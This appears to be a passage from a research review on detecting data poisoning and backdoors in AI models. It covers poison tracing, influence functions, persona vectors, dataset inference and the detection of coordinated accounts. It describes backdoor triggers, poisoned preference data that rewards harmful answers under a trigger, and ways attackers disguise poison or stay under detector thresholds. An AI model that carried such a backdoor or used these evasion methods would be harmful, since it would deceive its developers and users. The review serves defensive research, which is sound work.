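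In one backdoor attack on CIFAR-10, the average loss on the attacker's label was 0.09, a probability of about 91%. Unlearning a clean cluster of training examples lowered the loss to 0.02 (98%), because poison then made up a larger share of the remaining data. Unlearning a poisoned cluster raised it to 6.91 (about 0.1%). The difference is large enough that an approximate unlearning method is good enough.

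Shan and colleagues tested their tracing method on nine combinations of attack and dataset, covering six attacks and both image and malware data. They traced 1,000 misclassifications in each combination, with precision of at least 98.4% and recall of at least 96.8%. Each trace took between two minutes and three and a half hours on one graphics processor. Spectral signatures did nearly as well on simple backdoors. But when the trigger was a pair of glasses in photographs of faces, only 43% of the photographs flagged by spectral signatures were poisoned, compared with 99.5% for the tracing method.

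The poison that the search missed contributed little to the attack. Removing the missed photographs of people in glasses lowered the attack's success rate by 0.08 percentage points, whereas removing the same number of poisoned photographs at random lowered it by 1.02 points. Disguising the poison by moving its gradients closer to those of the clean data cut one backdoor's success rate from 99.5% to 28.3%, and the search still had a precision of 95.9%.

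The same procedure can also check whether poison caused an error. When an error has another cause, making the model forget either cluster should affect the error, so the first round of the search rules out neither cluster. In tests on about 2,500 errors not caused by poison, including errors on inputs that an attacker had altered after training, the procedure never attributed an error to the training data.

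All this assumes that the attack doesn't need the clean data. Clarke and colleagues' German backdoor did need it, since the model learned to link German with Michael from clean number lists, so the search might flag those lists as poisoned. Shan and colleagues also warn that an attacker could construct an error that makes the system blame an innocent supplier. They recommend that a person confirm any accusation and that developers keep reliable records of where data came from.

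*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that traces errors to participants instead of examples. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on their own data and send the server only their model updates. The server stores some of these updates and later searches them for the source of an error. In a 2024 version of the paper, the researchers also report that GAS and the method of Shan and colleagues performed worse in ordinary, centralised training when the data was unbalanced. This is a concern for web text, where some topics and languages are far more common than others.

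### Scaling to language models

In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, using an approximation of the Hessian that is much easier to invert. But calculating a training document's gradient still takes about as much computation as training on the document once, so scanning a whole pretraining corpus takes roughly as much computation as a training run. The gradients are also hard to store, because each one contains 7 billion numbers for a model with 7 billion parameters unless the defender compresses it.

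In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) look for the origins of an ability in groups of documents rather than single ones. They divide the Dolma 3 corpus into bins, estimate how its text influences a model's answers to questions about social reasoning, and add up the positive and negative influences in each bin. As a check, they make the model unlearn selected parts of the corpus and compare the effect with that of unlearning random text on the same topics.

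The experiment concerned an ability rather than an attack, but its comparison with random text on the same topics would also be useful against poison, because it separates the effect of particular documents from the effect of losing a whole subject. Totals for whole bins could reveal a campaign concentrated in one topic or source, but would probably not reveal 250 documents scattered over many bins.

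### Predicting what a dataset will teach

A defender can also start from a feared behaviour and estimate, before training, whether a dataset would teach it. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) identifies directions in a model's representations that correspond to traits such as malice, flattery and inventing facts. The paper describes the extraction as automatic, requiring only a definition of the trait in words. Personality changes after fine-tuning correlated strongly with shifts along these directions, which could also flag both whole datasets and single examples likely to cause unwanted changes.

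In its simplest form, the check measures how far the representation a(xᵢ) of each training answer lies along the trait direction v, a vector of length 1, and takes the average:

P(D) = (1/n) Σᵢ a(xᵢ) · v.

The defender compares this with the average for a baseline, such as the model's own answers to the same prompts. Like the sum of weak screening scores, the average over thousands of answers can reveal a shift too small to notice in any one of them. A harmless difference in style could also cause such a shift, so the defender would still have to read examples or train a small model to find out what the shift means.

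The directions seem fairly stable during training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions extracted early in pretraining still steer the finished model, so a developer might be able to extract them from a checkpoint saved before the suspect data was added. However, according to *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a model encodes the same trait differently depending on the character it is playing, and detectors built from the default assistant may work less well for other characters. Poison that teaches a model to adopt a persona, such as the answers that fitted Hitler's biography, might therefore be harder to measure with these directions.

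Attempts to predict behaviour from training data have also had mixed results. *Where do LLM values come from* tries to predict how post-training data would change a model's values, and calls the results "somewhat inconclusive". It suggests that its approximations may have been too simple.

*Predictive Data Debugging* (Bergen, Balsam and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a method for predicting which behaviours reinforcement learning on preference data will strengthen or suppress. In preference data, each prompt has a preferred and a rejected answer. The method traces each predicted change to the examples responsible, so that a developer can alter the dataset or the training process before training. An illustration on Goodfire's page groups the data under labels such as "Physics sycophancy" and "Jailbreaks as stories", and lists the concepts that the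 data would promote or inhibit.

A developer could read such a list without first deciding what to look for, which would be an advantage over checking one trait at a time. But a backdoor might still be hard to see in it. In the attack by Pathmanathan and colleagues, about 0.5% of the preference pairs rewarded harmful answers, and only when the prompt contained a trigger. A prediction averaged over all prompts would probably be that the dataset discourages harm, because nearly all of it does. As with Michael's number lists, the defender would have to think of examining the prompts that contain the trigger separately.

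### Searching without a suspected behaviour

Most of these methods work better when a developer already has something specific to investigate. Influence functions require a test case, poison forensics requires an error the model has made, and trait projection requires a trait to look for. A developer without a specific suspicion can check a list of feared behaviours, but would also need to know the trigger to find a backdoor.

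There are exceptions. Hammoudeh and Lowd's method needs a set of inputs that includes a target, but the defender doesn't have to know which input is the target. Bergen and colleagues aim to predict behaviours from the data itself. Egan and colleagues recovered a teacher's trait by comparing several datasets from that teacher.

The training examples themselves can also serve as test cases. Every poisoned example in an ordinary backdoor attack already contains the trigger, so nobody has to guess it, and the poisoned examples should have unusually high influence on one another. Khaddaj and colleagues searched 50,000 small images for groups of images that strongly influenced one another. A corpus of 100 million documents has about 5 quadrillion pairs, which is too many to compare.

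A defender could test a random sample instead. If 250 of the 100 million documents are poisoned, a sample of 1.2 million has about a 95% chance of including at least one, and that document's influence scores might then lead to the rest. But many clean documents would also lead to groups of highly influential documents, such as copies of the same article or pages made from the same template. The defender would have to distinguish the poisoned group from all of these without an error or complaint to indicate which group matters.

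## Dataset inference and the pooling of weak evidence

Researchers in privacy and copyright have a related problem. They want to know whether a given document was in a model's training data. A single document usually gives only weak evidence, so some now test whole collections instead.

### Membership inference

Membership inference means working out whether a particular example was in a model's training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) trained a second model to recognise how a classifier's predictions differ between its training examples and new ones. They found that classifiers trained by commercial services such as Google's and Amazon's could be vulnerable to this attack.

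For a language model, the simplest score is the loss on the text, which training on that text lowers. But predictable text has a low loss whether or not the model was trained on it. Other scores are meant to correct for this. Min-K% averages the loss over only the least predictable tokens, and a reference-based score subtracts another model's loss on the same text.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five such scores on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and a public training set, the Pile. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a random training example looks more like training data than a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was below 0.6 for every score and every type of text except computer code. One reason is that most documents appear only about once in training, among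 a huge number of others. Another is that unseen documents share a lot of text with the training data. In unseen medical papers, for example, 41% of the 7-grams also appeared in the training data.

*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and Shumailov, 2025) tested an attack that takes more compute because it requires training many reference models. The attack beat chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

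### From one document to a collection

Dataset inference tests whether a model was trained on a particular dataset. Pratyush Maini and others introduced it in 2021 for classifiers, which tend to place their training examples further from the boundaries between classes than new examples. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to language models.

Suppose a novelist suspects that a model trained on their published books. The novelist supplies passages from the books, called the suspect set, and similar passages that the model cannot have seen, such as unpublished drafts, called the held-out set. The test has four steps:

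1. Divide each set into two parts, A and B.
2. Calculate 52 membership scores for every passage.
3. On the A parts, label suspect passages 0 and held-out passages 1, and fit a linear model that predicts the label from the scores. This gives each score a weight.
4. On the B parts, use these weights to calculate one combined score per passage, and run a t-test on whether the suspect average is lower than the held-out average.

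The weights have to be learned because the most useful scores vary with the type of text. The last step uses new passages because 52 weights would separate the passages they were fitted to at least slightly, even if the model had seen neither set.

Maini and colleagues repeated the test with ten random divisions and combined the p-values as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₀). Their significance threshold of 0.1 is stricter than it looks, because ten p-values of 0.01 combine to about 0.096.

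With 1,000 training examples and 1,000 unseen ones, dataset inference on the largest Pythia model gave p-values below 0.1 for all 20 subsets of the Pile, and often below 10⁻³⁰. More than half of the subsets needed only about 100 examples. Comparing two unseen sets of 500 examples produced no false positives. By contrast, Min-K% had an AUC close to 0.5 on single Wikipedia passages from the Pile.

These results are compatible because averaging removes most of the noise. If scores are normally distributed, an AUC of 0.55 corresponds to a shift of about 0.18 standard deviations. At a 1% false positive rate, a test on single passages would detect only 1.6% of the training passages. But the average scores of 1,000 training passages and 1,000 non-training passages would differ by about 4 standard errors. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that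 membership inference works on language models only when the tester has multiple documents.

### Differences in date and style

A difference between the two sets is evidence of training only if they would otherwise be alike. In WikiMIA, a common benchmark for membership inference, the training articles are older than the unseen ones, and Min-K% had an AUC of about 0.7. The AUC was still 0.7 when Maini and colleagues replaced the training articles with other older articles from the Pile that the model had not trained on, so the score was detecting the age of the text. Similarly, when Duan and colleagues took their unseen Wikipedia articles from August 2023 onwards, several years after the training articles, the best AUC for the largest model rose from 0.58 to 0.80.

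*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed how widespread the problem was. Its "blind" baselines try to separate training examples from unseen ones without using the model. A blind baseline beat the best reported attack on all eight published benchmarks the paper examined. On WikiMIA, a classifier based on word counts caught 94.7% of the training articles at a false positive rate of 5%, compared with 43.2% for the best attack. A rule that only looked for dates in the text caught 52.3%. Choosing papers from neighbouring months only partly removed the problem, because topics change quickly. Papers posted in March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those posted in February to mention GPT-4 or contain a marker from one conference's template.

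Pooling makes this problem worse because it amplifies any consistent difference, whatever the cause. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) collected 1,400 posts by one blogger, shuffled them and fine-tuned a model on 450. They ran the 2024 test on two groups of posts that the model had not seen. The test wrongly identified one group as training data, with a p-value of 0.002 or less in all five versions of the experiment. A text classifier could barely tell the two groups apart (AUC 0.52 to 0.59). Each post has its own subject, so several passages from one post are not independent evidence. Zhao and colleagues add that an author could deliberately supply mismatched drafts to support a false accusation.

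In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) object more generally that an accuser can't know the false positive rate without knowing how the same model would have scored the text if it hadn't been trained on it. Finding out would mean retraining the model without the text, but nobody outside the company knows the full training set, and retraining a large model is too expensive.

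### Synthetic held-out text

Zhao and colleagues tried to create the missing held-out set. They cut the suspect text into short snippets, fine-tuned a language model on some of them, and had it write new endings for the others. The real endings became the suspect set and the synthetic endings the held-out set. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart (AUC 0.52), but it almost always recognised paraphrases by GPT-4 (AUC 0.99).

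To correct for the remaining difference, they trained one classifier on the text alone and another on the text plus the membership scores. If the second is significantly better at telling real endings from synthetic ones, the extra information must come from the suspect model. This test gave the right answer for the blog posts and for 16 subsets of the Pile. But four of the 16 unseen sets had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, so they were correctly left unflagged at the 0.05 threshold used here but would have been false positives at the 0.1 threshold used in 2024.

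In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested whether both methods and a third, CoDeC, could detect training on particular datasets in 25 models. Only 201 of 335 results were correct. The original test flagged the training sections of two benchmarks even though the OLMo 2 models had not trained on them, probably because those sections differ in style or difficulty from the test sections used for comparison. CoDeC measures how often showing the model another example from the same dataset makes it less confident, so it needs no held-out set. However, it gave nearly the same scores to seen and unseen parts of a dataset.

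The synthetic method did worst on small datasets. With 2,000 documents from each source, it detected none of the 16 training sets and raised four false alarms, so it was right in 12 of 32 cases. Always answering "no" would have been right in 16. The generator had too little text to learn from, so its endings were easy to recognise. When the endings came from a generator trained on nearly all the text, the method was right in 23 cases and raised no false alarms. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that open records of where training data came from are still more reliable than any of these tests.

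Other methods work with less access to the model. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) describes one that needs only the model's output text, not its probabilities. The method fine-tunes the suspect model on part of the collection and measures how much the model's outputs change on the rest. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) describes another method that doesn't need probabilities, but it fails when the model was trained on fewer than half of the examples.

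An owner can avoid needing a held-out set by planting evidence in advance. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), the owner publishes data designed to make a model trained on it respond to a secret prompt with a secret answer, which is a backdoor used as a watermark. The owner then counts how many tokens of the answer are among the model's top 20 predictions. If the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and was not trained on the data, each token has a 20/50,000 chance of being among them. Three hits out of five would happen by chance about once in 1.6 billion tries. The false positive rate is known exactly, which answers the objection that Zhang and colleagues raise.

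### Detecting a collection and identifying its documents

Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, measured how much harder it is to identify which documents in a collection were used for training than to detect that some were. They divided long documents into passages and compared each passage with unseen ones to get a p-value, p. A document's score is the average of cot(πp) over its passages. Because cot(πp) is 0 when p is 0.5 but about 32 when p is 0.01, a few passages with very low p-values can outweigh many uninformative ones.

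They test a collection by comparing the distribution of its document scores with that of unseen documents. They identify individual documents with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, set here to limit the expected share of false accusations in the resulting list to 10%. The table shows results for collections of 30 to 100 documents, half of them from the training data.

| Documents | AUC for one document | Collections detected | Training documents identified |
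|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers, pretraining | 0.76 | about 75% to 100% | under 10% |
| Synthetic web text, fine-tuning | 0.85 | 97% to 100% | under 33% |
| Medical questions and answers, fine-tuning | 0.97 | 100% | about 75% |

Even when every scientific paper in a collection came from the training data, the test identified only 11% to 13% of them. Detection also became unreliable when training documents were rare. When they made up 10% of each collection of synthetic web text, the test detected 9% to 26% of the collections, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

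Niu and colleagues still need unseen documents that match the suspect ones. When their medical comparison set contained too many long answers, the share of false accusations exceeded the 10% limit in one setting.

### Applying the same logic to poison

Unlike the novelist, who wants to find out whether a model trained on a known text, a developer checking for poison already knows what the model will train on and wants to find out whether any of it is malicious.

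A developer could pool evidence of poisoning in the same way. They could score a new batch of data and a trusted batch for perplexity, toxicity and several traits they are worried about, use half of each batch to learn how much weight to give each score, and compare the weighted averages on the other half. Learning the weights would help because a defender seldom knows which score will detect the poison. But a significant result would show only that the batches differ, which could be due to a new contractor or a change of topic.

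This comparison, like any plain average, is also weaker when poison is rare. At a poison rate of 1%, the test needs about 10,000 times as many examples as it would for an entirely poisoned batch.

Synthetic held-out text is less useful here because a generator trained on the suspect batch could learn to reproduce the poison and put it in both sets. The two-classifier correction also discounts any difference visible in the text, but in a poisoned dataset that difference may be the evidence. For the same reason, a blind baseline could serve as a poison detector if the developer had a well-matched trusted batch. The classifier in *Phantom Transfer* had a matched clean dataset of this kind, and it might have separated whole datasets even though it performed poorly on single answers.

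Dataset inference applies directly when investigators have found a poisoned dataset and want to know whether a downloaded model was trained on it. They would still need similar text that the model was not trained on.

### Set-level tests of suspected poison

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* compares two versions of a dataset, one known to be clean and one under suspicion. Its Conformal Separability Test trains a model on each. For an input x, each model gives every possible label y a p-value, which is low if the label would be unusual for that input. The test flags x if no label is plausible under both models, that is, if

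max over y of min(p₁(x, y), p₂(x, y)) ≤ ε.

If both datasets were independent and clean, the probability of this would be at most 1 − (1 − ε)², or 9.75% when ε is 0.05. An effective trigger makes it happen much more often, because the attacker's label is implausible under the clean model and every other label is implausible under the poisoned model.

On CIFAR-10, with a small patch as the trigger, the test missed about 1.2% of poisoned images and flagged about 1.6% of clean ones. For Witches' Brew, an attack that keeps labels correct and worked 35% of the time, it missed 9% and flagged 3%. However, the researchers prepared new poisoned images for the test. A defender who doesn't know the trigger could try the suspect training examples as inputs, but these experiments did not test that. *SCR* (2026), a more recent detector for image backdoors, needs only a small set of clean labelled images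 instead of a clean version of the whole dataset, and assumes no knowledge of the trigger, the target label or the poison rate.

A person or a language model can also read a sample of the dataset and predict what it would teach. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) assembled 6,575 fine-tuning datasets that change a model's behaviour in ways unrelated to their apparent subject. In a test on 64 datasets, machine-learning researchers correctly predicted a side effect in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A frontier language model was right in 86%, though larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones. The task was to predict which behaviour a dataset would cause, so the results do not show how often a reader would raise a false alarm about ordinary data. The task would probably also be harder for a defender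 with no list of candidate behaviours.

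## Coordinated accounts on social platforms

Social platforms have dealt with a similar problem for much longer than language model developers have. Someone who runs a thousand accounts can make each one look like an ordinary user, but the accounts still have to act together to have any effect. Platforms can look for this coordination in their records of who did what, when and from where.

### Deception, not content

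Facebook defines coordinated inauthentic behaviour as the use of connected accounts or Pages to deceive people about who runs them and what those people are doing. Fundraisers and grassroots campaigners also coordinate, but they are open about who they are. *Removing Additional Inauthentic Activity from Facebook* (Gleicher and Rodriguez, 2018) announced the removal of 559 Pages and 251 accounts, many of which posted sensational political stories to draw visitors to websites full of advertisements. Because such posts were often indistinguishable from legitimate political debate, Facebook judged the accounts by their conduct, such as using fake identities or posting the same story in dozens of groups.

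Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy has changed since then, but it still applies whatever the content or ideology. It now covers only operations in which false identities are central and the operators try to evade detection or appear authentic. An earlier version also required that the operators mainly seek to manipulate public debate.

A detector can measure whether accounts behave alike, but this doesn't show who controls them or whether they are deceiving anyone.

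### From actions to clusters

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, describe the usual method. In one of their case studies, they applied it to 11,669 Twitter accounts that discussed the White Helmets, a volunteer organisation in the Syrian civil war:

1. List each account's actions, in this case the tweets it retweeted. Leave out accounts with fewer than ten retweets.
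2. Give each action a weight, so that sharing a popular tweet counts for less than sharing an obscure one.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between the weighted lists of every two accounts.
4. Keep the strongest 0.5% of the links and extract the groups of accounts that are still connected.

Suppose that half of 10,000 accounts retweeted one message and only five retweeted another. A standard weighting gives the popular message a weight of log 2, or about 0.7, and the obscure one log 2,000, or about 7.6. The similarity calculation multiplies the weights of the two accounts being compared, so if both retweeted the obscure message, that counts about 120 times as much as if both retweeted the popular one.

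The same steps work with other actions. Pacheco and colleagues expected operators to paraphrase their posts with language models but keep the same hashtags to reach the same audience. They therefore linked accounts that posted identical sequences of at least five hashtags on the same day. They found 1,809 such accounts in tweets from around the 2018 US midterm elections. In another case study, they looked for accounts that took turns using the same usernames. One group of six accounts shared seven names, some for Donald Trump and some against him, and appeared to be raising money from both sides.

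They also checked whether a tool that scores accounts one at a time would have found the same accounts. In two of the three case studies where they could compare, most of the coordinated accounts had scores typical of humans.

### Finding a group through weak links

A group can stand out even when most of the links in the network are due to chance. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 accounts are coordinated, and that this raises the similarity of each pair within the group by 2.5 standard deviations. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, some of the 5 billion pairs in the network will exceed 6 standard deviations by chance, so the most similar pairs would mostly be innocent accounts.

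The defender instead keeps every link above 4.5. About 17,000 of these links are due to chance, and about 113 connect coordinated accounts. The chance links are spread over the whole population, so they rarely join more than about 20 accounts into one cluster, whereas the 113 links are all among the same 100 accounts. About 85 of those accounts end up in one cluster. About 45 innocent accounts end up there too, because chance links connect them to the group, either directly or through another innocent account.

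*Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) treats the scores as a large table of noise containing a small block with a raised average. It derives limits on detection from the sizes of the group and the population and the strength of the signal. As with other kinds of poison, a group that is detectable in theory may take too much computation to find. In the example, checking every possible group of 100 accounts could reveal a shift as small as about 0.6, but there are about 10³⁴² such groups.

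### Two million accounts in a month

*Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, which applied this approach on a large scale at Facebook and Instagram. SynchroTrap matches two accounts' actions if the actions involve the same object and occur within a short time of each other, such as an hour. The object can be the action's target, such as a Page, or the IP address it came from. SynchroTrap then compares the accounts' matched actions over a longer period, such as a week, and groups accounts with enough in common. Facebook discarded clusters below about 200 accounts to avoid false alarms.

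The table shows the results for August 2013. Facebook's security staff estimated the precision by checking random samples.

| Activity | Campaigns | Accounts | Precision | Missed by Facebook's other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page likes | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% | 76% |
| Instagram follows | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% | 89% |
| Logins | 321 | 564,000 | 100% | 98% |
| App installations | 74 | 164,000 | 100% | – |
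| Photo uploads | 29 | 120,000 | 100% | – |

These figures don't include recall, because nobody knows how many malicious accounts SynchroTrap missed.

Cao and colleagues suggest that attackers synchronise their accounts partly for economic reasons. Attackers have a limited number of machines, which they may rent by the hour, and their customers often want a certain number of likes or followers by a deadline. Spreading the work over more time or more addresses would make detection harder, but would also cost more and bring in less.

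### How much an attacker can get away with

Researchers have tried to calculate how much fraud can escape such detectors. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes an earlier Facebook system that looks for at least n accounts that all liked the same m Pages, with the likes for each Page falling within a set time window. Facebook keeps the real limits secret, but the paper uses 20 accounts, 5 Pages and one week as an example.

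They first consider a "greedy" attacker, who adds as many likes as possible to one Page before moving on to the next. With N accounts and M Pages, this attacker can immediately add at most

(m − 1)N + (n − 1)M − (n − 1)(m − 1)

likes without detection. With 1,000 accounts and 100 Pages, that is 5,824 likes instead of 100,000. All 1,000 accounts can like the first four Pages, but only 19 can like each of the others. After that, the attacker has to add likes slowly, at fewer than 20 per Page per week.

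An attacker could do better by having each of the 1,000 accounts like 30 of the 100 Pages at random. That would produce 30,000 likes, and almost certainly no 20 accounts would have liked the same five Pages. But CopyCatch can also search for near matches. For any five Pages, about 27 of the accounts would have liked at least four, so a rule requiring only four of the five would catch them. Beutel and colleagues point out that finding the attacker's best strategy is a version of a mathematical problem from 1951 that remains unsolved.

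Facebook staff investigated 22 randomly chosen clusters and found that all of them resulted from deception. Only five consisted of fake accounts. In 13 cases, malicious browser extensions had added the likes, so a screen for fake accounts would probably have missed those clusters.

Cao and colleagues also give an upper limit on how many accounts can act on one target without SynchroTrap detecting them. The number is less than the number of ways to choose half of the time windows in the detection period. This limit is 35 for seven windows but about 10⁴⁹ for the 168 hourly windows in a week, where it is no practical restriction and the attacker's costs matter much more.

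### FRAUDAR and camouflage

Fraudulent accounts can also try to look normal by following celebrities or reviewing popular products. Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, designed a detector that this camouflage doesn't affect. It looks for a group S of accounts and customers (the people or products that receive the fake follows or reviews) with an unusually high density,

g(S) = (1/|S|) Σ 1/log(dⱼ + c).

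The sum covers every link from an account in S to a customer in S. |S| is the number of accounts and customers in S, dⱼ is the total number of links that customer j receives from anyone, and c is a small constant, set to 5 in the experiments. Links to popular customers count for less. If an account in S follows a celebrity outside S, that changes neither the links inside the group nor the customers' totals, so it doesn't lower g(S).

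The algorithm starts with everyone and repeatedly removes whichever account or customer contributes least to the total. It then returns the densest group it encountered along the way. Hooi and colleagues prove that this group is at least half as dense as the densest group in the data. It follows that m₀ fraudulent accounts serving n₀ customers can escape detection with at most

2(m₀ + n₀) · g* · log(m₀/λ + c)

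fake links, where g* is the density of the group that FRAUDAR returns. λ is the smallest share of any customer's links that is fake. The result relies on the assumption that customers want enough fake links to make a noticeable difference to their popularity.

Suppose g* is 0.25 and at least half of each customer's links are fake. Then 50 accounts can give 1,000 customers at most about 2,400 fake links, or 2.4 each. With 1,000 accounts the limit is about 7,600, so 20 times as many accounts provide only about three times as many fake links. Mixing in honest links until only 5% of each customer's links are fake would raise the limit for 50 accounts by only about 50%.

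A very dense group of honest users, such as real fans, raises g* and loosens the bound. FRAUDAR may then return that group instead of a somewhat less dense group of fraudsters. The bound also limits only the density of the fraud, not its total amount. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) reports that FRAUDAR is vulnerable to fraudsters who make their activity less synchronised.

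Hooi and colleagues tested FRAUDAR on 1.47 billion Twitter follows from 2009. It returned a group of 4,031 followers and 4,313 accounts they followed, in which 68% of the possible links existed. In random samples from the group, 57% of the followers and 40% of the followed accounts looked fraudulent or no longer existed, compared with 25% of other accounts with similar numbers of followers. The group was clearly suspicious, but a platform could not safely ban every account in it.

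### Where the labels come from

Researchers testing a detector need to know which accounts were coordinated, and they usually rely on a platform's decision to remove them. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026) uses a common benchmark of 26 datasets, which Seckin and colleagues assembled from control accounts and accounts in known influence operations.

Labels based on platform takedowns favour detection methods that resemble the platform's own. Suppose an operation has 1,000 accounts and the platform removes the 600 that post in unison, while the other 400 are labelled as controls. A detector that finds only the same 600 appears to have perfect recall, though its true recall is 60%. A detector that finds all 1,000 appears to have 400 false positives. Public takedown reports are also incomplete, since Meta states that they don't cover all of its enforcement.

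If the control accounts are randomly chosen users, a detector can do well just by flagging anyone very active, because most people post rarely. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) recommends comparing bots with genuine users who post just as often.

Iannucci and colleagues examined seven kinds of coordinated behaviour in 26 labelled datasets. For nearly every kind, they could extract a group of accounts that acted together significantly more than expected. But a group's density did not indicate how well it matched the labelled operation. Missing labels could explain some of the mismatch, but we would also expect it if many dense groups are innocent.

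### Fans, protesters and share buttons

Ordinary people often act in unison. Protesters agree on hashtags, fans promote a new song on the day of its release, and a major news event leads thousands of strangers to post the same link. Pacheco and colleagues mention that share buttons on news sites also produce identical messages.

Pacheco and colleagues' results include several ambiguous cases. The largest cluster in one day of election tweets had 404 accounts, all of which had used an app that automatically posted messages to President Trump after gun deaths. In tweets about the 2019 Hong Kong protests, accounts that shared the same images formed one cluster in favour of the protests and two against. The method can't determine whether any of these clusters was deceptive, and the researchers recommend that a person inspect each one.

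The fourth step of their method also causes false alarms, because some links are always in the top 0.5%, even if nobody is coordinating. They suggest shuffling the accounts' actions at random to see how much similarity chance alone would produce. Iannucci and colleagues compare several such models of chance. Accounting for chance removes coincidences, but not fans, who really are acting together.

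Leaving a fan club's posts out of a training corpus harms its members much less than banning them from a platform, but routinely leaving out posts from protest movements could bias a model against those movements.

### Accounts run by language models

Many detectors look for accounts that repeat one another, but language models make repetition easier to avoid. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; a version appeared in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn of groups of AI-controlled accounts that each have a lasting identity, pursue a shared goal in different words and adapt to people's responses. The researchers expect varied posting times and local slang to defeat detectors that look for synchronized behavior, and think operators could train their accounts to imitate the statistical patterns of a real grassroots movement. They still recommend that platforms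 continuously monitor for unusual coordination to make attacks more expensive.

According to *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, Yang and Menczer found a large network of Twitter bots that used ChatGPT to promote cryptocurrency scams. But the evidence that accounts run by language models are harder to detect comes mainly from simulations. In *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026), detectors that use the network of connections between accounts had F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 60% to 70% on simulated accounts run by language models, compared with 85% to 95% on older datasets. One set of detectors averaged 61.9% accuracy when a small language model controlled the accounts, compared with 72.7% and 80.5% on two earlier simulations.

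These detectors classify individual accounts as bots or humans, so the results don't show how well a search for coordinated groups would work. The simulated accounts also didn't have to earn money or meet a customer's deadline. An operator who sells followers can vary everything the accounts write, but the accounts must all follow the customer. An operator who only wants to spread an idea has more freedom, because the accounts only need to share the meaning of their posts. *TeleTwin* (2026), a simulation of the messaging service Telegram, is designed partly to test how much of this coordination can be detected by comparing the meanings of posts.

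### Fake participants and rigged votes

Researchers have applied the same idea to fake participants in model training. In federated learning, an attacker can register many fake participants whose updates all push the shared model in the same direction. FoolsGold, a defence that Fung and colleagues introduced in 2018, gives less weight to participants whose updates are too similar. If Hᵢ is the sum of participant i's past updates, the weight before some further adjustments is

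wᵢ = 1 − maxⱼ cos(Hᵢ, Hⱼ),

where j ranges over the other participants. Fake participants with a similarity of 0.98 get a weight of 0.02, while an honest one whose closest match is 0.1 gets 0.9. Adding more fakes doesn't help the attacker, and the method can work even when they outnumber the honest participants. It does require honest participants to have fairly different data, and it can't catch an attacker who uses only one account.

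Votes on model leaderboards are open to similar manipulation. Sites such as Chatbot Arena show visitors two anonymous answers and ask which is better. Huang and colleagues showed in 2025 that a visitor can usually work out which model wrote an answer, and so can keep voting for a favourite. A single vote is not evidence of manipulation, since people disagree about answers. But if a model normally wins half of its comparisons, an honest voter would choose it 20 times out of 20 only about once in a million. An attacker could avoid this test by casting each vote from a different account, but would then need many more accounts. Developers can also train models on these votes, and a rigged vote then has the same effect as the swapped preference labels that Pathmanathan and colleagues planted.

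### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is the most prominent propaganda campaign that researchers suspect of targeting training data. Schroeder and colleagues point out that its sites duplicate articles across hundreds of domains, are awkward to use and have few human visitors, which suggests that they exist mainly for web crawlers. This evidence of intent is not conclusive, because a campaign to manipulate search results might look much the same, as might one whose operators were paid per article.

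DFRLab found tens of thousands of the network's pages in Common Crawl, which is evidence of exposure. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) reports that the network has also placed material in several language editions of Wikipedia, where crawlers may later collect it or chatbots may find it in a search.

Evidence of an effect on trained models is much weaker. Schroeder and colleagues describe how a model could learn false stories in its next training run, but they don't measure this. A chatbot that cites a Pravda site may have found it through a web search, which doesn't change the model. To show that training had an effect, researchers would have to turn off web search and compare models trained with and without the network's pages. Even a model that repeated one of the network's claims might have learned it from Russian state media, whose posts the network copies.

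### Records that scraped text lacks

SynchroTrap uses five pieces of information about each action: the account, the time, the type of activity, the target and the IP address. A document in a web corpus usually comes with its URL and crawl date. It may also include an author's name and publication date, but anyone can invent those. A single page can contain comments from a hundred people, and converting it to plain text often removes what little information it had about who wrote each one.

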